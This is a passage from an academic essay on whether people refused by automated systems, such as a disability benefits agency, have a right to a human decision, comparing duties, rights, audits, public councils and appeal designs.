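Individual rights against automated decisions went largely unused for decades. Huq found that France's 1978 law and the EU's 1995 directive seemed to have had little practical effect, and that only one German court decision appeared to have touched on the directive's version of the right. The history of American criminal procedure also makes him pessimistic, because half a century of procedural rights has shown how readily the state finds other ways to exert its power.

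*The right to human decision* warns that the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear, and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. An applicant has only her letter to go by. An advantage of audits, which Huq prefers, is that a regulator with the agency's records could find out how long officials spent on each file and how often they disagreed with the software.

But regulators have limited staff and may not know where to look. The Dutch investigation of Uber began with complaints from drivers. Lawsuits can also reveal information that helps other people. The scholar Ng, whom Pasquale quotes, argues that American due process has produced the fullest disclosure of how automated systems work, because the government has to justify the systems' results. If regulators alone could enforce the requirement, the public would lose that source of information.

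Agencies also need to know what their own systems are doing. Strandburg (2019) argues that debates about explanation have focused on the people a system decides about, although explanations matter just as much for designing the system. When an institution divides many decisions among many people, those who set the goals, those who write the criteria and those who apply them have to explain things to one another. A disability official who reads every refusal might notice that the questionnaire covers whether applicants can cook but not whether they can do it safely, and tell the people who wrote it. If officials read only the contested refusals, they will see fewer such problems, and mainly in the cases of people who are good at complaining.

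*Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) would give the public a say much earlier, through a "Right to AI", a collective right to help govern the systems that affect people's lives. It describes rights to contest a decision or have it explained as important but narrow, because they mostly let individuals correct or clarify a system's output. The proposed right extends to a system's objectives, its use of data and the risks it may take, and people would exercise it through local AI councils and public audits, among other means. A council of claimants and carers could have the question about cooking rewritten before it caused any wrongful refusals, whereas a claimant can appeal only after being refused.

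Mushkani and colleagues draw on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969), whose rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. They warn that organisations may invite people to take part without giving them any power. An agency that only showed its council a finished questionnaire would be on one of the lower rungs.

Even a powerful council may choose badly. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and replaced a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes with human judgment, which had a far lower success rate. A council's approval of the software also would not mean that anyone had considered a particular applicant's case. Councils and audits can improve the rules that an agency applies to everyone, but they cannot give an applicant what Tasioulas or Susienka thinks the applicant is owed.

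### Whether the requirement is a right in disguise

A supporter of the requirement might call it the more modest proposal, because it creates no new right and only specifies how institutions must carry out duties they already have. Brand and Nannini similarly put duties before rights. They quote the philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote that a right has effect only through its corresponding obligation, and they want people to see explainable AI as part of a moral duty and not merely as a right.

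Starting with the duty does not remove the right, however, because on Brand and Nannini's account a directed duty and a claim-right are the same relation. Suppose software refuses an applicant correctly and promptly, and the agency explains why. If the agency has still wronged her because no human decided, then she had a claim to a human decision, whatever the legislature called it. If the agency has not wronged her, it did not owe the duty to her, and the duty is more like a duty to publish a list of the software it uses. A legislature might have good reasons to impose such a duty, but Brand's argument from reciprocity would not be one of them, because it concerns what one person owes another.

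Shany suggests that a machine's decision might wrong an applicant by implying that machines rank above humans. The power to decide someone's fate places the decision-maker above that person, so at least some people may see this implication in automated decisions. If that is an insult, it is an insult to the applicant, which is a reason to give her a right.

The best reply is that a human decision is a condition of keeping a duty the agency already has, not an additional duty. A patient, for example, has a claim to careful surgery, so the surgeon must be sober. The patient can complain about a drunk surgeon, but nobody thinks the law had to invent a right to a sober one. Brand and Nannini similarly argue that explanations are valuable because they help people fulfil duties they already have.

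This reply works only if the agency cannot fulfil its existing duty without a human. If the duty is only to pay everyone who qualifies, and software makes fewer mistakes than officials, the agency does not need a human to fulfil it. The duty must therefore include consideration by a person, and whether it does depends on the area of law.

Existing law clearly requires a human decision-maker in some areas. Huq points out that if an American judge may not take the place of a jury in a criminal trial, a machine can hardly do so. In 2016, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. The court based this limit on due process, so it did not need a new right. Huq also thinks it is hard to make sense of a "hearing" without a person to listen to the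 arguments or read them. The Australian court in *Tickner* likewise found a duty of personal consideration in an existing statute. But a statute that only requires an agency to pay anyone who meets certain criteria may contain no such duty, and adding a human decision-maker would then give claimants something new.

International lawyers face a similar choice between creating rights and finding them in old texts. Shany's *How far can you go?* (2025) examines "dynamic interpretation", through which courts and other bodies give existing human rights treaties new content. For example, they have interpreted freedom of conscience to protect conscientious objectors, and the right to privacy in the home to protect against air pollution. Shany considers whether the right to privacy can also cover algorithmic fairness and transparency, which he takes to include a right to a human decision.

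This route is quicker than negotiating a treaty, and it does not require anyone to admit that existing rights are inadequate. *Unbearable likeness* (2025) describes the view behind it, that the existing human rights framework can deal with new technologies, but reports that support for this view is waning.

Shany thinks interpretation must have limits, and looks for them in a treaty's wording, its drafters' common intention and the parties' legitimate expectations. The same considerations help in interpreting a benefits statute. If the statute requires "an officer" to decide, the wording favours a human. The drafters surely pictured a human, but they may never have considered an alternative, and perhaps cared only that somebody made the decision. Claimants may expect a human simply because they have always had one. Where the wording does not address the question and the other evidence is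 this weak, a court that insisted on a human would be making new law.

The claim that the requirement is modest is therefore right about juries and about statutes that call for personal consideration, but not about decisions in general. Where the requirement would be new, its supporters should have to make the same kind of case that, according to Shany (2023), advocates of new human rights have made in the past. Calling the proposal a duty should not excuse them. In any case, the burden on an agency is hardly modest, since the agency in the earlier example would have to provide 1,000 human decisions instead of 30.

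### Combining a duty with a right

A legislature could combine a duty on the agency with a right for the applicant. It could require an official to make every refusal and also let the applicant have a refusal set aside if no official really made it. She would get a human decision without having to ask, and she could go to court if the agency broke the rule. She would need evidence, so the agency should record what the official read and give her that record on request.

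Much would depend on the remedy. Huq mentions but does not pursue the choice between a property rule and a liability rule. Under a property rule, the agency may not let software refuse someone without that person's consent. Under a liability rule, it may do so if it pays compensation. Suppose the compensation is £50, each case would take an official an hour at £60, and 30 of the 1,000 people the software refuses claim the money. The agency would pay £1,500 in compensation and save £60,000 in officials' time. A court should therefore treat the refusal as void, so that the agency gains nothing by it.

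She would also need an ordinary appeal, because the official might get her case wrong. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of consultation submissions, quotes the academics Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller. They want a right to human review whenever AI has assisted a decision, "even if the final decision is made by a human". An appeal gives her a second person's judgment, which is useful if the first official trusted the software too much.

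A prohibition with exceptions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, is more flexible but easier to weaken, because a legislature can authorise automated refusals by statute. According to Huq, Italy's 2003 data protection code banned courts from relying solely on automated processing but gave people dealing with private bodies only a right to object. That division fits the view that human judgment matters most when the state judges its citizens, but anyone who copied it would have to decide which of the two rules applies to a benefits agency.

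The cheapest design is to offer only a human appeal. American state rules described in MS Law Group's *Legal lines around AI* require a company to give the main reasons for an adverse decision, let the person correct inaccurate data and offer an appeal with human review. The National Australia Bank took a similar position in its submission to the consultation, arguing that the same accountability should apply to human and AI decisions. A right to appeal would be enough if people used it and the reviewers were independent, but in the earlier example 970 people never appealed.

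*Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) would strengthen the appeal by turning a right to object into a "right to negotiate with a human" after the software has decided. It warns against appointing a "token human" and says the reviewer must understand how the system works and what data went into it. Negotiation suits a disability benefit less well than a bank loan, because the two sides might agree on a smaller loan, but an agency should not offer half the money to someone entitled to all of it.

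An appeal alone is reasonable for the buyer of the cracked phone case, who can write to the shop and has only six pounds at stake. It works poorly for a benefit whose applicants need help with daily life, because the impairment that entitles someone to the money may also keep her from appealing. The agency's duty has to come first in her case, and a relative or an advice charity should also be able to enforce it on her behalf.
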